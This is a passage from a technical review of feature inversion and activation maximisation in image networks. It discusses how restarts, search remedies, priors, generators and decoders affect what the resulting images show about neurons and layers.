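Restarts on a trained ResNet18 also point to ambiguity. In the preprint *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026), an independent researcher, inverted the network's responses to 16 photographs, using three starting images for each. The search used 2,000 steps of Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each pixel, and a prior that favoured smooth images.

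Shu measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that differ only in scale and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average results were:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Response to the found image and target response | 0.958 |
| Found image and original photograph | 0.035 |
| Found images from different starts | 0.101 |

The searches nearly matched the target with images that had little in common pixel by pixel. If the two responses have the same size, a cosine of 0.958 corresponds to a relative squared error of 2 × (1 − 0.958) = 0.084, or about 8%. This is slightly lower than the 10–20% in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments, though for a different network. The searches may have partly failed, but with such a small error, failure alone is unlikely to explain images almost unrelated to the originals.

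Both cosines are hard to judge without a comparison. ReLU outputs are never negative, so even two unrelated photographs can produce responses with a cosine well above zero. The pixel cosine can be low for images with the same content in different places. A pixel cosine of 0.035 therefore shows that the search did not recover the original pixels, but the found images might still contain recognisable parts of the photograph.

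### Using the original forward pass

Shu concludes that matching the target is the wrong goal because it doesn't determine a unique image. His alternative, source-grounded feature inversion, also uses the forward pass that produced the target. It runs the original photograph through the network and keeps each stage's local derivatives, which depend on the ReLUs the photograph activated.

The method then works backwards from the target layer to the pixels in a single pass. Write s for the response of a later stage, divided by its number of channels, and J for the matrix of derivatives from the earlier stage to the later one. Backpropagation computes Jᵀs, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. This signal has the right shape for a response of the earlier stage, but it is a gradient and not an estimate of that response. Shu therefore multiplies it by a matrix G:

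estimated earlier response = G Jᵀs.

Shu uses the same G for every photograph and fits it in advance with a form of linear regression on 4,096 images, to bring the estimates as close as possible to the real responses. A second fitted matrix corrects part of the remaining error. On the 16 photographs, the resulting images had an average pixel cosine of 0.939 with the originals, compared with 0.035 for the search. Each image took about 0.14 seconds instead of 24, not counting the time to fit the matrices.

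The derivatives also carry information about the photograph, especially in the early layers, where the pattern of active ReLUs follows its edges and textures. These figures therefore don't show that ordinary inversion failed to find information in the features. In his own control experiment, Shu combined the features of photograph A with the derivatives recorded for photograph B, and the resulting image matched B. In ResNet18, its cosine was 0.939 with B and only 0.034 with A. The opposite combination gave 0.939 with A and 0.032 with B.

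The image resembled the photograph that supplied the derivatives rather than the one that supplied the features, so a close resemblance to the original cannot show that the target layer preserved the original's details. Shu acknowledges that the two methods use different information and produce different kinds of inverse, and he doesn't treat resemblance to the original as proof of a correct result. The features do have some influence. Setting them all to zero made the image zero too. Different channels of ResNet18 also gave different images, with an average cosine of 0.497 between them. In a vision transformer, the choice of features mattered more.

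Source-grounded inversion may help show how a feature arose from a particular photograph, whereas ordinary inversion shows what can be learned about the photograph from the features alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi drew the same distinction when comparing their method with DeConvNet, an earlier technique that also relies on activations recorded in intermediate layers. They said that DeConvNet shows how a network obtains an output, while inversion shows what information the output preserves.

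### Measuring lost information without a search

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did not search for an image to measure how much information each layer loses, so spurious local optima could not affect their main results. For every convolutional layer, they took a small patch of the layer's input and the outputs of all its filters at that position, then fitted a linear formula to predict the patch from those outputs. The best fit for such a formula can be calculated directly and exactly. They fitted it on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on 8,000 others.

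Their measure, recoverability, is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the patches).

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average patch.

Across nine trained classifiers, recoverability generally fell with depth. In seven of the networks, the first layer with filters wider than one position scored about 1.0 and the last such layer scored 0.1 to 0.4. The last one scored 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0, where the layer before it scored 0.49. This supports the view that deep layers lose detail even when no search is involved.

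Spiridonov and colleagues found a more consistent predictor of recoverability than depth. They counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches and divided this count by the number of output channels. Recoverability fell as this ratio rose in every network, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91. The size of a layer is not enough to predict how much of its input one can recover, since four layers of ResNet50 with the same patch size and number of channels had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

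They also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones while keeping the same input patches. The difference in recoverability between trained and random weights varied by architecture, so Badger's results for random weights do not transfer directly to trained networks. To find the cause, they gave the random weights one property of the trained weights at a time. Copying the trained singular vectors, the input directions the layer responds to, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which set how strongly the layer responds to each direction, tended to lower it, as did copying how often each unit is active. Training therefore seems to have opposing effects on how much of its input a layer preserves.

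These figures do not measure the total information lost. Spiridonov and colleagues treat recoverability as a lower bound, because a larger decoder with a small neural network recovered more from the layers that compress their input. Each figure also describes only the step from a layer's input to its output, not the whole path from the pixels.

Testing one patch at a time also ignores the overlap between receptive fields. Suppose a layer has 128 input channels, 128 output channels, 3×3 filters and a stride of 1. One patch contains 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 values, but the layer has only 128 outputs at that position, a ninefold reduction. Away from the border, the filters also overlap the patch at 24 other positions. Over the whole image, the layer produces as many numbers as it receives, and feature inversion can use all of them. A layer may therefore have low recoverability for single patches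 even though its full response determines much of the image.

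## Do different starting points give the same activation-maximisation image?

Activation maximisation doesn't try to match a recorded response, so researchers often judge a search by repeating it from different starting points and comparing the resulting images. Restarts have mostly led to the same image in small networks, but they often lead to different images in larger ones. This sometimes happens because a search failed, and sometimes because the unit responds strongly to more than one kind of image.

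### Random starts in small and large networks

Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches for each unit from random starting points. Most produced much the same image, and the final activations were close too. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation could have many peaks of different heights. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or such units tend to have a single dominant peak.

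Similar final activations from different starting points would be only weak evidence for a single peak, because searches on the white image problem with 2ⁿ local maxima also end at nearly equal scores. If the searches also produce similar patterns, they are unlikely to have got stuck on separate peaks. They could still all have reached the same lower peak, if most starting points lead there.

The networks had sigmoid hidden units and small input images, both of which make a search easier. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function whose slope is never exactly zero, so no search could start on a perfectly flat plateau. The digit images had 784 pixels and the patches of natural images had 144.

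Size or complexity seems to matter even without ReLUs. When Erhan and colleagues enlarged the patches from 12×12 to 20×20 pixels, the searches no longer converged to a single maximum. They suspected that the larger patches were too varied for one simple pattern to represent a unit.

*Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) compared ten random starts on units of much larger networks. Its method, XDream, searches for an image generator's best input code by repeatedly selecting and recombining the codes whose images activate the unit most. Across starts, the standard deviation of the final activation was below 10% of the activation itself. The images differed pixel by pixel but shared colours and shapes.

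Xiao and Kreiman also started some searches from the photographs that activated a unit most, and others from those that activated it least. The starting photograph made no difference in an early layer, but in later layers, starting from photographs that activated the unit more led to somewhat higher final activations. Searches from poor starts still improved at least as much as the others, so Xiao and Kreiman doubt that these searches got stuck. They may have needed more than the 10,000 images allowed per search. However, XDream uses no gradients and its generator tends to produce natural-looking images, so gradient ascent on pixels could behave differently.

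### Poor local maxima in digit classifiers

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, describe searches that did get stuck. They wanted images on which two classifiers disagree, so that people's judgements could show which classifier is more like human vision. For example, classifier A should detect a 7 but no 3, while classifier B should detect a 3 but no 7. The score is the smallest of the probabilities that each of these four conditions holds, so it is close to 1 only when all four probabilities are.

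A low score does not prove that a search failed, because there may be no image on which the two classifiers disagree. But if a search from another starting point reaches a high score for the same classifiers and digits, the earlier search did fail. Golan and colleagues made up to five attempts whenever a search ended with a score below 0.85.

For classifiers of handwritten digits, ordinary gradient ascent ended at poor local maxima more often than a slower method did. The slower method estimates the slope for each pixel by a finite difference,

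(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h,

where f is the score and h is the amount by which the pixel changes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the method began with h = 1, which compares a black pixel with a white one. Each time the search converged, Golan and colleagues halved h, until it reached 1/256.

The one-pixel function with a spurious maximum at black shows why a large h can help. Ordinary gradient ascent takes a pixel at x = −0.5 to black, but a finite difference with h = 1 compares a score of 0.49 at x = 0.5 with a score of 0.10 at x = −1, where the permitted range ends. The estimate therefore leads towards white, the better maximum. With h = 0.25, the scores are 0.025 at x = −0.25 and 0.075 at x = −0.75, so the search would again move towards black. Starting with a large h therefore lets the search cross a small dip, and reducing h later gives more accurate slopes near the peak.

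This takes two evaluations per pixel, or 1,568 for one step on a 28×28 digit. A 224×224 colour image would need about 300,000. The slower method also tested several step lengths at every step, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the large h.

For classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, ordinary gradients rarely led to poor local maxima, and most searches needed only one attempt. Golan and colleagues suggest that these classifiers may have a smoother objective. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, about four times as many as the digits, so a larger input does not always make the search harder. The cause remains uncertain because the two groups of classifiers also differed in design, and Golan and colleagues give no failure rates.

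### Units that respond equally to different images

Restarts can differ even when every search succeeds. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, take an example from the brain. A complex cell in the visual cortex responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The position of the bands is the phase, φ. A standard model of the cell squares the outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and adds them:

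cos²φ + sin²φ = 1.

Every phase gives the same maximum activation, so different starting points lead to different images with equal activations. The differences between the images show that the cell's activation does not depend on phase.

Restarts can also miss this kind of tolerance. Suppose the response is 0.9 + 0.1 cos φ instead. It never falls below 80% of its maximum, but its only peak is at φ = 0, and gradient ascent reaches that peak from almost every start. All the images would show bands in the same place, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the cell responds strongly only when the bands are there. Cadena and colleagues found that four of six searches for one model cell ended at the same image, even though the cell's response stayed above 80% of the maximum at every phase.

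Their solution is to search for a batch of images at once. Leaving out the image prior, the objective is

f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images),

where λ sets how much diversity counts. They measure distance by the responses in the layer just before the unit, so that the images differ in ways the network registers. In the example with one peak, six images spaced evenly around the cycle have an average response of 0.9. Showing every phase therefore costs only 10% of the activation.

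Using the smallest distance matters because, if the objective rewarded the average distance, three images could end up at one phase and three at the opposite phase. The average would be high, but the batch would contain only two different images.

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to VGG-19, an image classifier, and raised λ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90% of its maximum. In one early layer, the smallest distance between images was 2 to 100 times as large as in searches without the diversity term. The largest increases may be partly due to plain searches ending at almost identical images. A network with random weights allowed much less diversity, so most of the tolerance came from training.

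The batches showed that some units responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded only to a shape in a fixed place, though its colour and scale could vary. To check this, Cadena and colleagues made an image twice as large as the receptive field and optimised it so that every crop would activate the unit. The crops activated texture units almost as strongly as separately optimised images did, but they activated shape units much less strongly. ResNet-50 had hardly any texture units in its early layers, although it was trained on the same photographs.

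*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a search for dissimilar images that excite neurons in mouse visual cortex, with checks in living animals. One part of a neuron's receptive field tolerated shifts of a fine texture, while the other part needed a fixed, coarser pattern.

Different images with equal scores can also belong to the same peak, connected by a path along which activation stays high. The phases of a perfect complex cell form a continuous ring, so one can move between any two of them without losing activation. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for similar paths in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. When they blended two photographs that the network confidently assigned to the same class, the classification loss usually rose at some point between them. They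 then altered the blend with the highest loss by an almost invisible amount, and a path through the altered image kept the loss low, with only negligible bumps.

A drop in score halfway between two images therefore does not prove that they are separate peaks. The evidence is weaker for activation maximisation, because the loss is close to zero for every confidently classified image, while an activation can keep rising.

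### Starting from different kinds of photograph

Some units respond to images that look very different from each other. A unit for the class "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to shelves of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Starting the search from random noise does not determine which of these scenes it will produce, and different parts of the image may develop into different scenes.

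Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose the starting images deliberately. For each class, they grouped about 1,300 training photographs into ten clusters by how a late layer responded to them. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started a search from the blurry result. For the bell pepper unit, the searches produced images of a single red pepper, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. In a version of AlexNet, the images for each unit showed no noticeable variety in the first two layers, but became increasingly varied from the third layer onwards.

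These images do more than preserve their starting photographs. The start clearly influences the result, since it supplies the colours and general layout, but the search redraws the details. When Nguyen and colleagues started from blends of two ostrich photographs, the search usually produced one type of scene or the other, not a mixture. Sometimes it replaced the starting scene entirely. Stuffed and cut-open peppers both turned into whole peppers, and for one hidden unit a photocopier and a truck both turned into a yellow dog.

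A missing type of image is therefore hard to interpret. If no stuffed peppers appear, the stuffing may not affect the unit's activation, or the search may have moved away from a weaker peak for stuffed peppers to a stronger one for whole peppers. The number of clusters, which Nguyen and colleagues set by hand, also limits how many types can appear.

A search that ends below the maximum has failed to find the strongest image, but its result can still show what the unit responds to. One search for an image that activates the "fishing reel" unit started from a fish on grass and added more fish and no reels. The result may be far from the maximum, but it suggests that fish help to activate the unit even without a reel.

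### Restarts on a model of brain responses

Bladon and Bent (2026) report five restarts for each of seven regions of the visual cortex in their preprint *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity from the responses of other networks, here a vision transformer trained on video. Bladon and Bent optimised a greyscale still image for 3,000 steps. The objective was the average predicted activation of the chosen region minus the average for the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty. The subtraction discourages images that excite many regions at once.

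The general content of the images stayed the same across restarts, but the arrangement changed. For the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, Bladon and Bent found eyes, noses or mouths in the image from every restart, but in different layouts. For a region that responds to motion, all five images contained streaks, even though they were still.

The most consistent images were for the parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings. All five showed parallel straight lines. Bladon and Bent were least willing to interpret these images, because the lines do not obviously depict a place. Agreement between restarts shows that the search is repeatable, but the resulting image may still be hard to understand.

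The strongest image for the face area activated it about four times as much as a photograph of a face. The values are in standardised units, where zero is roughly the average response:

| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

Bladon and Bent used only one drawing and one photograph, so the ratio is a rough guide.

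Across restarts for the face area, the clarity of the faces varied more than the activation did, and the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The objective rewards anything that raises the predicted activation, whether or not a person can recognise it. For example, a colour version of the search reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale image, but covered the face with coloured tints and fine texture. Bladon and Bent think the extra freedom let the search add patterns that excite the network without looking like a face.

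Another weakness is that the ranking used only the target region's activation, whereas the search maximised the difference between that activation and the activation of the rest of the cortex. A restart with lower target activation could have scored higher on the objective by exciting the other regions less. The top-ranked image therefore did not necessarily come from the most successful search.

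Bladon and Bent recommend looking at several restarts and choosing a representative image, but someone who expects a face is likely to pick the image that most resembles one. In their main figure, they replaced one of the five images for the face area with the clearest face their method had produced, so the restarts look more face-like than an unselected sample would.

They acknowledge that five restarts are too few for formal statistics. Low-precision arithmetic also made searches from identical noise diverge, although the results still looked like faces. TRIBE v2 was trained on moving video, so a still image repeated as a clip differs slightly from its training data.

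### How to read a set of restarts

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six searches that began from the same noise with the same settings and produced similar but not identical images. Differences of that size between random starts are therefore not evidence that the choice of start matters, so it helps to repeat the search from one start before comparing different ones.

The scores should be values of the full objective, including any penalty. The tolerance for treating two scores as equal depends on the purpose. A tolerance of 10% would hide the gap between ordinary gradient ascent and ProxyGrad on ResNet18.

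| Scores | Images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Similar | The starts lead to the same peak |
| Equal | Different | Ambiguity, or searches that all fell short by the same amount |
| Unequal | Similar | Some searches are unfinished, or details that are hard to see affect the score |
| Unequal | Different | The searches with lower scores failed to find the maximum |

Even when different starting points give similar scores and images, the unit may respond almost as strongly to a very different image, as the imperfect complex cell does. A batch search with a diversity term can reveal this.

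Different images with equal scores suggest that the unit tolerates the differences or responds to several kinds of object. It is also possible that every search stopped below the maximum score, which one can check by trying a different search method. If that method reaches a clearly higher score, none of the original searches found the maximum, and their images may differ only because the searches stopped in different places.

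If the images look alike but their activations differ, more optimisation steps may close the gap. If they don't, the difference may come from fine texture, in which case the general content of the image is more trustworthy than the exact activation.

When different starting points give different scores as well as different images, the highest score is the best estimate of the maximum, but the lower-scoring images can still be informative. Suppose one run for the grocery store unit produces shelves of fruit, and another produces a shopfront with 80% of that score. The shopfront image isn't the maximum, but if photographs of real shopfronts also activate the unit strongly, it shows something the unit responds to that the fruit image leaves out.

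## Which remedies improve the search, and what do they change?

When most starting points lead to poor optima, restarting the search is unlikely to help, so researchers have looked for ways to change the search itself. Some remedies change only how the search moves from one image to the next. They still rank images by the unit's activation, or in inversion by the match to the target, and they exclude no images. If such a search reaches a higher activation, it has found a better solution to the same problem. Other remedies change the problem by favouring natural-looking images or excluding most images. The best image under these rules may not be the one that activates the unit most.

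Both kinds of remedy usually make the pictures look better. Checking whether the search itself has improved requires comparing the original unit's activations, without any penalty.

### Searching over frequencies instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The Fourier transform, F, converts pixels into a list of the waves' strengths and positions, and F⁻¹ converts the list back. *Feature Visualization* popularised searching over this list, with extra weight on the coarse patterns. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the method as

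x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w holds a fixed weight for each frequency, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If no weight is zero, every image can still be produced by some z, and its activation is the same as before.

The weights change how fast each pattern grows. If a pattern with weight w has strength u = wz, a gradient step changes z by η · w · ∂f/∂u and therefore changes u by η · w² · ∂f/∂u. For the same ∂f/∂u, a weight of 3 makes the pattern grow nine times as fast as a weight of 1.

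A made-up unit shows why this can lead to a different optimum. Let a be the strength of a coarse pattern and b the strength of a fine one, both between 0 and 1, and let

f = a + 2b − 4ab.

The unit responds to either pattern, but each weakens the response to the other. Its activation has two local maxima, 1 for a purely coarse image and 2 for a purely fine image. The table shows two searches from a blank image with a step size of 0.1.

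| Step | Equal weights (a, b) | Weight of 3 on the coarse pattern (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.10, 0.20) | (0.90, 0.20) |
| 2 | (0.12, 0.36) | (1.00, 0.04) |
| 3 | (0.08, 0.51) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| End | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Once b passes 1/4, the gradient pushes a down, and once a passes 1/2, it pushes b down. The pattern that grows first therefore suppresses the other. Rescaling keeps both maxima and changes only which starting points lead to each. In this example the weighted search ends at the lower maximum, so rescaling doesn't always lead to a better answer.

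*Feature Visualization* also rescales colours, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. With both changes the images seemed much better and developed faster, although the article cautions that the methods are hard to compare fairly because they need different settings. It leaves open whether the frequency search is only faster or also reaches different optima. Ordinary searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that they were slow. But the frequency search seemed to produce fewer fine patterns when all other priors were off, which could mean it was heading for a different optimum.

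Rescaling slows the growth of fine patterns but doesn't prevent it, so a persistent gradient can still build them up. Fel and colleagues used this method to make ten images for each of the 1,000 class units of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suggest that the extra weight on coarse patterns stops working when a network is very deep.

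### Shifting and rotating the image

Another common remedy moves the image slightly at random before each step. *Feature Visualization* shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These random changes can push a search out of a shallow optimum. They also replace the activation f(x) with its average over all the transformations τ,

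E[f(τ(x))],

so the search looks for an image that works well in many positions.

This average penalises fine patterns heavily. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum and responds most to alternating light and dark stripes one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark and changes the response from 1 to −1, so the average over the two positions is 0. For a unit that prefers smooth stripes repeating every 32 pixels, the same shift only reduces the response from 1 to 0.98.

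Random shifts suppress the fine patterns that often make an optimum unrepresentative, but they also hide a feature's real response to fine texture or an exact position. Transforming the image can also greatly reduce activation. In the ResNet18 experiment by Linse and colleagues, blurring and rotating the image cut the average activation by about two thirds. The resulting images may be easier to interpret, but the search became worse at finding the highest activation.

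### Softening the backward pass

Satkiewicz and colleagues keep the original objective and change only the direction of each step, by softening the on/off switch of every ReLU in the backward pass. If a ReLU's input varies across nearby images along a bell curve centered one standard deviation below zero, about 16% of those images would switch the ReLU on, so the backward pass lets through about 16% of the gradient. If the curve is centered one standard deviation above zero, it lets through about 84%. They also soften max pooling, sharing the gradient among the responses in a window instead of sending it only to the largest.

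Gradient ascent with softened gradients was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, taking five steps of fixed length towards a chosen class. Compared with ordinary gradient ascent, it clearly improved 14 of 15 scores (five measures on three networks). The largest gain was in infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the class score when parts of the image change. Infidelity fell by a factor of 5.5 on a ResNet50, 3.3 on a VGG network and 2.8 on a transformer. When softened gradients were also used in three other explanation methods, 46 of the 60 scores across all four methods improved and seven got worse. None of the measures tests how close the search gets to the maximum.

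A sixth measure, the similarity between explanations for different classes, gives some reason for caution. These explanations should not resemble each other, but on the ResNet50 their similarity rose from 0.002 with ordinary ascent to 0.212 with the softened version. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the search reuses features that the classes share. But the softened direction could also add content of its own, as ProxyGrad may have done. After ten steps towards "ostrich", randomly chosen photographs without ostriches show necks, eyes and beaks, as we would hope. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested only class units and left hidden units to future work.

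### Penalties on neighbouring pixels

When many images satisfy the objective equally well, a prior can select among them, which a better search cannot do. A total-variation penalty sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, though some versions use another power. Multiplied by a weight λ, it serves as the penalty R(x) in both activation maximisation and inversion.

The effect of a smoothness penalty depends on what the unit measures. Suppose a unit computes the sum of two pixels, a + b, and the target is 2. Every pair with that sum is a preimage, and the penalty (a − b)² selects (1, 1). The pair (2, 0) matches the target just as exactly, so the response gives no reason to prefer either one. If the original was (2, 0), the penalty has replaced an edge with a flat area.

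If the unit computes the difference a − b instead, the penalty also prevents an exact match. With d = a − b and λ = 0.25, the search minimises (d − 2)² + 0.25d². The minimum is at d = 1.6, so the edge comes out too weak, and even a perfect search leaves a squared error of 0.16.

*Feature Visualization* makes the same criticism of frequency penalties in general, because they discourage real edges along with noise. Blurring the image after every step is also a frequency penalty, since it shrinks each wave pattern by an amount that depends on its frequency. Blurring the gradient, however, only rescales the search steps, so a fine pattern can still form if the gradient keeps pointing toward it.

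### Fixing the strength of every frequency

Fel and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. Their method, MACO, describes each wave pattern by its magnitude r, which is its strength, and its phase φ, which is its position. It fixes every magnitude at the average for ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases for the largest value of

E[f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))].

The transformations τ are random crops and added noise. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes keeps fine patterns at their natural strength, needs no penalty weight, and halves the number of values to search over.

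Fixing the magnitudes also excludes almost every image, including most photographs, because few images have exactly the average magnitudes. For example, the two-pixel unit f = ReLU(2a − b − 1) takes images with one coarse component, a + b, and one fine component, a − b, whose phases can only be plus or minus. If the average magnitudes are 2 and 1, only four images remain: (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) and the same two with both signs reversed. The best of them is (1.5, 0.5), with a response of 1.5. Without the constraint, the best image of the same norm is about (1.41, −0.71), with a response of about 2.5. The MACO image therefore shows two bright pixels, although brightening b lowers the unit's response.

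In a real image the phases can vary continuously, so MACO has far more freedom. But it still has to include every frequency at its average strength, so even for a unit that responds only to plain stripes, the image will contain other patterns. Fel and colleagues hide the less important areas with a map, which they calculate by averaging the pixel gradients over the whole search.

MACO produced recognisable images for vision transformers and other large networks on which the earlier frequency method had failed. Fel and colleagues also report better scores, but only for class units. One of the scores measures how closely an image resembles photographs of its class. A method that forces images to have natural frequencies has an advantage on that score, whether or not it finds stronger activations.

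### Letting a generator draw the image

A learned generator is a stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, search for a code y that makes

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

as large as possible, where G turns the code into an image. They also keep each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs. Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the responses of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Its training rewarded it for matching the original's pixels and features and for fooling a second network that tried to tell its images from real ones.

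The search can reach only images that G can produce. This makes the results look almost like photographs and probably also makes the search easier. When Nguyen and colleagues used generators that start from a convolutional layer, the images contained many repeated fragments. They suggest that each number in such a code controls only a small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately, with nothing to specify, for example, whether the picture should contain one robin or four. In a code from a fully connected layer, each number can affect the whole image. However, the convolutional codes are also much longer, which could explain the difference.

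The generator limits what the images can show, so a poor image may result from the generator rather than the unit. The generator rendered human and animal faces badly, even for hidden units that seem to respond to faces. Image quality also fell when the network under study was a GoogLeNet or a ResNet instead of CaffeNet.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the step size, number of steps and penalty weight that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. Their results are good evidence that a generator makes images clearer, but they do not show that it finds higher activations.

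### Asking for a range of images

A single image cannot show everything that excites a unit, so some methods look for a set or distribution of images instead. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the distribution of natural images, p, and look for a distribution q whose average activation is at least m. From all the distributions that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to p, meaning the one with the smallest

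KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

The solution makes each image more common according to its activation s(x):

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is just large enough for the average activation to reach m. The constraint is soft because it applies only to the average, so some images can fall below m. In the made-up example below, exp(β) = 10, so each extra unit of activation makes an image ten times as common.

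| Kind of image | Activation | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0 | 90% | 32% |
| Photographs with a weak feature | 1 | 9% | 32% |
| Photographs with a strong feature | 2 | 1% | 36% |
| A noise pattern | 5 | one in a billion | 0.004% |

Searching for the maximum without a penalty would return the noise pattern. The new distribution almost never includes that pattern, but its images show strong features far more often than ordinary photographs do.

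Zhou and colleagues use the same framework to explain what a penalty does. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so the penalty acts as a rough model of natural images. But even if that model were perfect, the most likely image need not be typical. For example, if each pixel follows an independent bell curve centred on grey, the most likely image is uniform grey, yet almost every sample is speckled.

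They draw samples with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, they also nudge the image in the direction that raises the activation. They tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a large image model. Each feature was a direction in a layer's responses that a second network had learned to pick out, rather than a single unit. They compared the method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating images. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept.

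| Method | Average activation | Image quality score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| Soft constraint | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.92 |

Zhou and colleagues tuned all three methods to reach similar activations and found that people could interpret the soft constraint's images more easily. Because the activations were similar, the comparison does not test which method searches best. The result could also hold even if the diffusion model added some of the content the images share. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that influence the model.

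Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, let the researcher choose the activation directly. They define a unit's inverse set as all the natural-looking images x with

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂.

The method then searches for generator codes whose images stay within this range and differ from each other as much as possible, as measured in a layer of CaffeNet. Once ten images are in the range, further small steps produce hundreds more.

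Inverse-set sampling for a CaffeNet unit known to detect faces produced mostly human faces at activations between 170 and 200, and furry dog faces at activations between 260 and 300. Activation maximisation would probably have shown only the dog faces, although the unit also responds to people. Sampling therefore helps with unrepresentative optima as well as ambiguity.

The images for three class units were also more varied than those from an earlier sampling method with the same generator. For the volcano unit, the average distance between images was 5.58 instead of 4.82. This comparison favours the new method, which tries to increase the same distance used to measure variety. Rewarding the total distance also allows the images to form a few tight clusters. Cadena and colleagues avoided this problem by using the smallest distance. Finally, the samples cover only the part of the inverse set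 that the generator can produce.

### Replacing the search with a decoder

One can avoid search failure in inversion by training a second network, a decoder, to turn responses back into images. Lifted inversion and source-grounded inversion also replace the usual search, but neither learns a decoder from pairs of responses and images. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* describes decoders g that minimise the average of

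‖x − g(Φ(x))‖²

over ImageNet photographs. For a given response, the best possible output is the average of all the natural images that produce it, weighted by how common they are.

That average may not be a preimage. Suppose a unit computes x², the target is 1, and the preimages 1 and −1 are equally common. A decoder that always outputs 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. A decoder that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1 every time. Training therefore favours 0, even though the unit's response to 0 is 0 instead of the target 1.

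An average of preimages can also be a preimage itself. For the unit ReLU(2a − b − 1), the inputs (1.8, −0.4) and (0.4, −3.2) both give a response of 3, and so does their average, (1.1, −1.8), because the unit, unlike x², is linear between those two inputs. One can find out which case applies by passing the decoder's output back through the original network and measuring the feature error.

Averaging the possible originals blurs the details on which they differ, so the blur can show which details are uncertain. Decoders for AlexNet recovered the colours and rough positions of objects even from its last layer, while gradient-search images from the deep layers were sharper but had lost both. The results are compatible because gradient search can settle on any image, and many images with the wrong colours come close to the target response. Decoders learn from natural photographs, among which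 the same response makes some colours much more likely than others.

The decoder can also fill in details from its training alone. In one experiment, the features came from greyscale images and contained no colour information, but the decoder still produced colour pictures, usually with the right colours for sky, sea and grass. It sometimes left people grey and sometimes chose the wrong colour. A green lawn in its output therefore shows that the features identify the lawn as grass, but it doesn't show that they record its colour.

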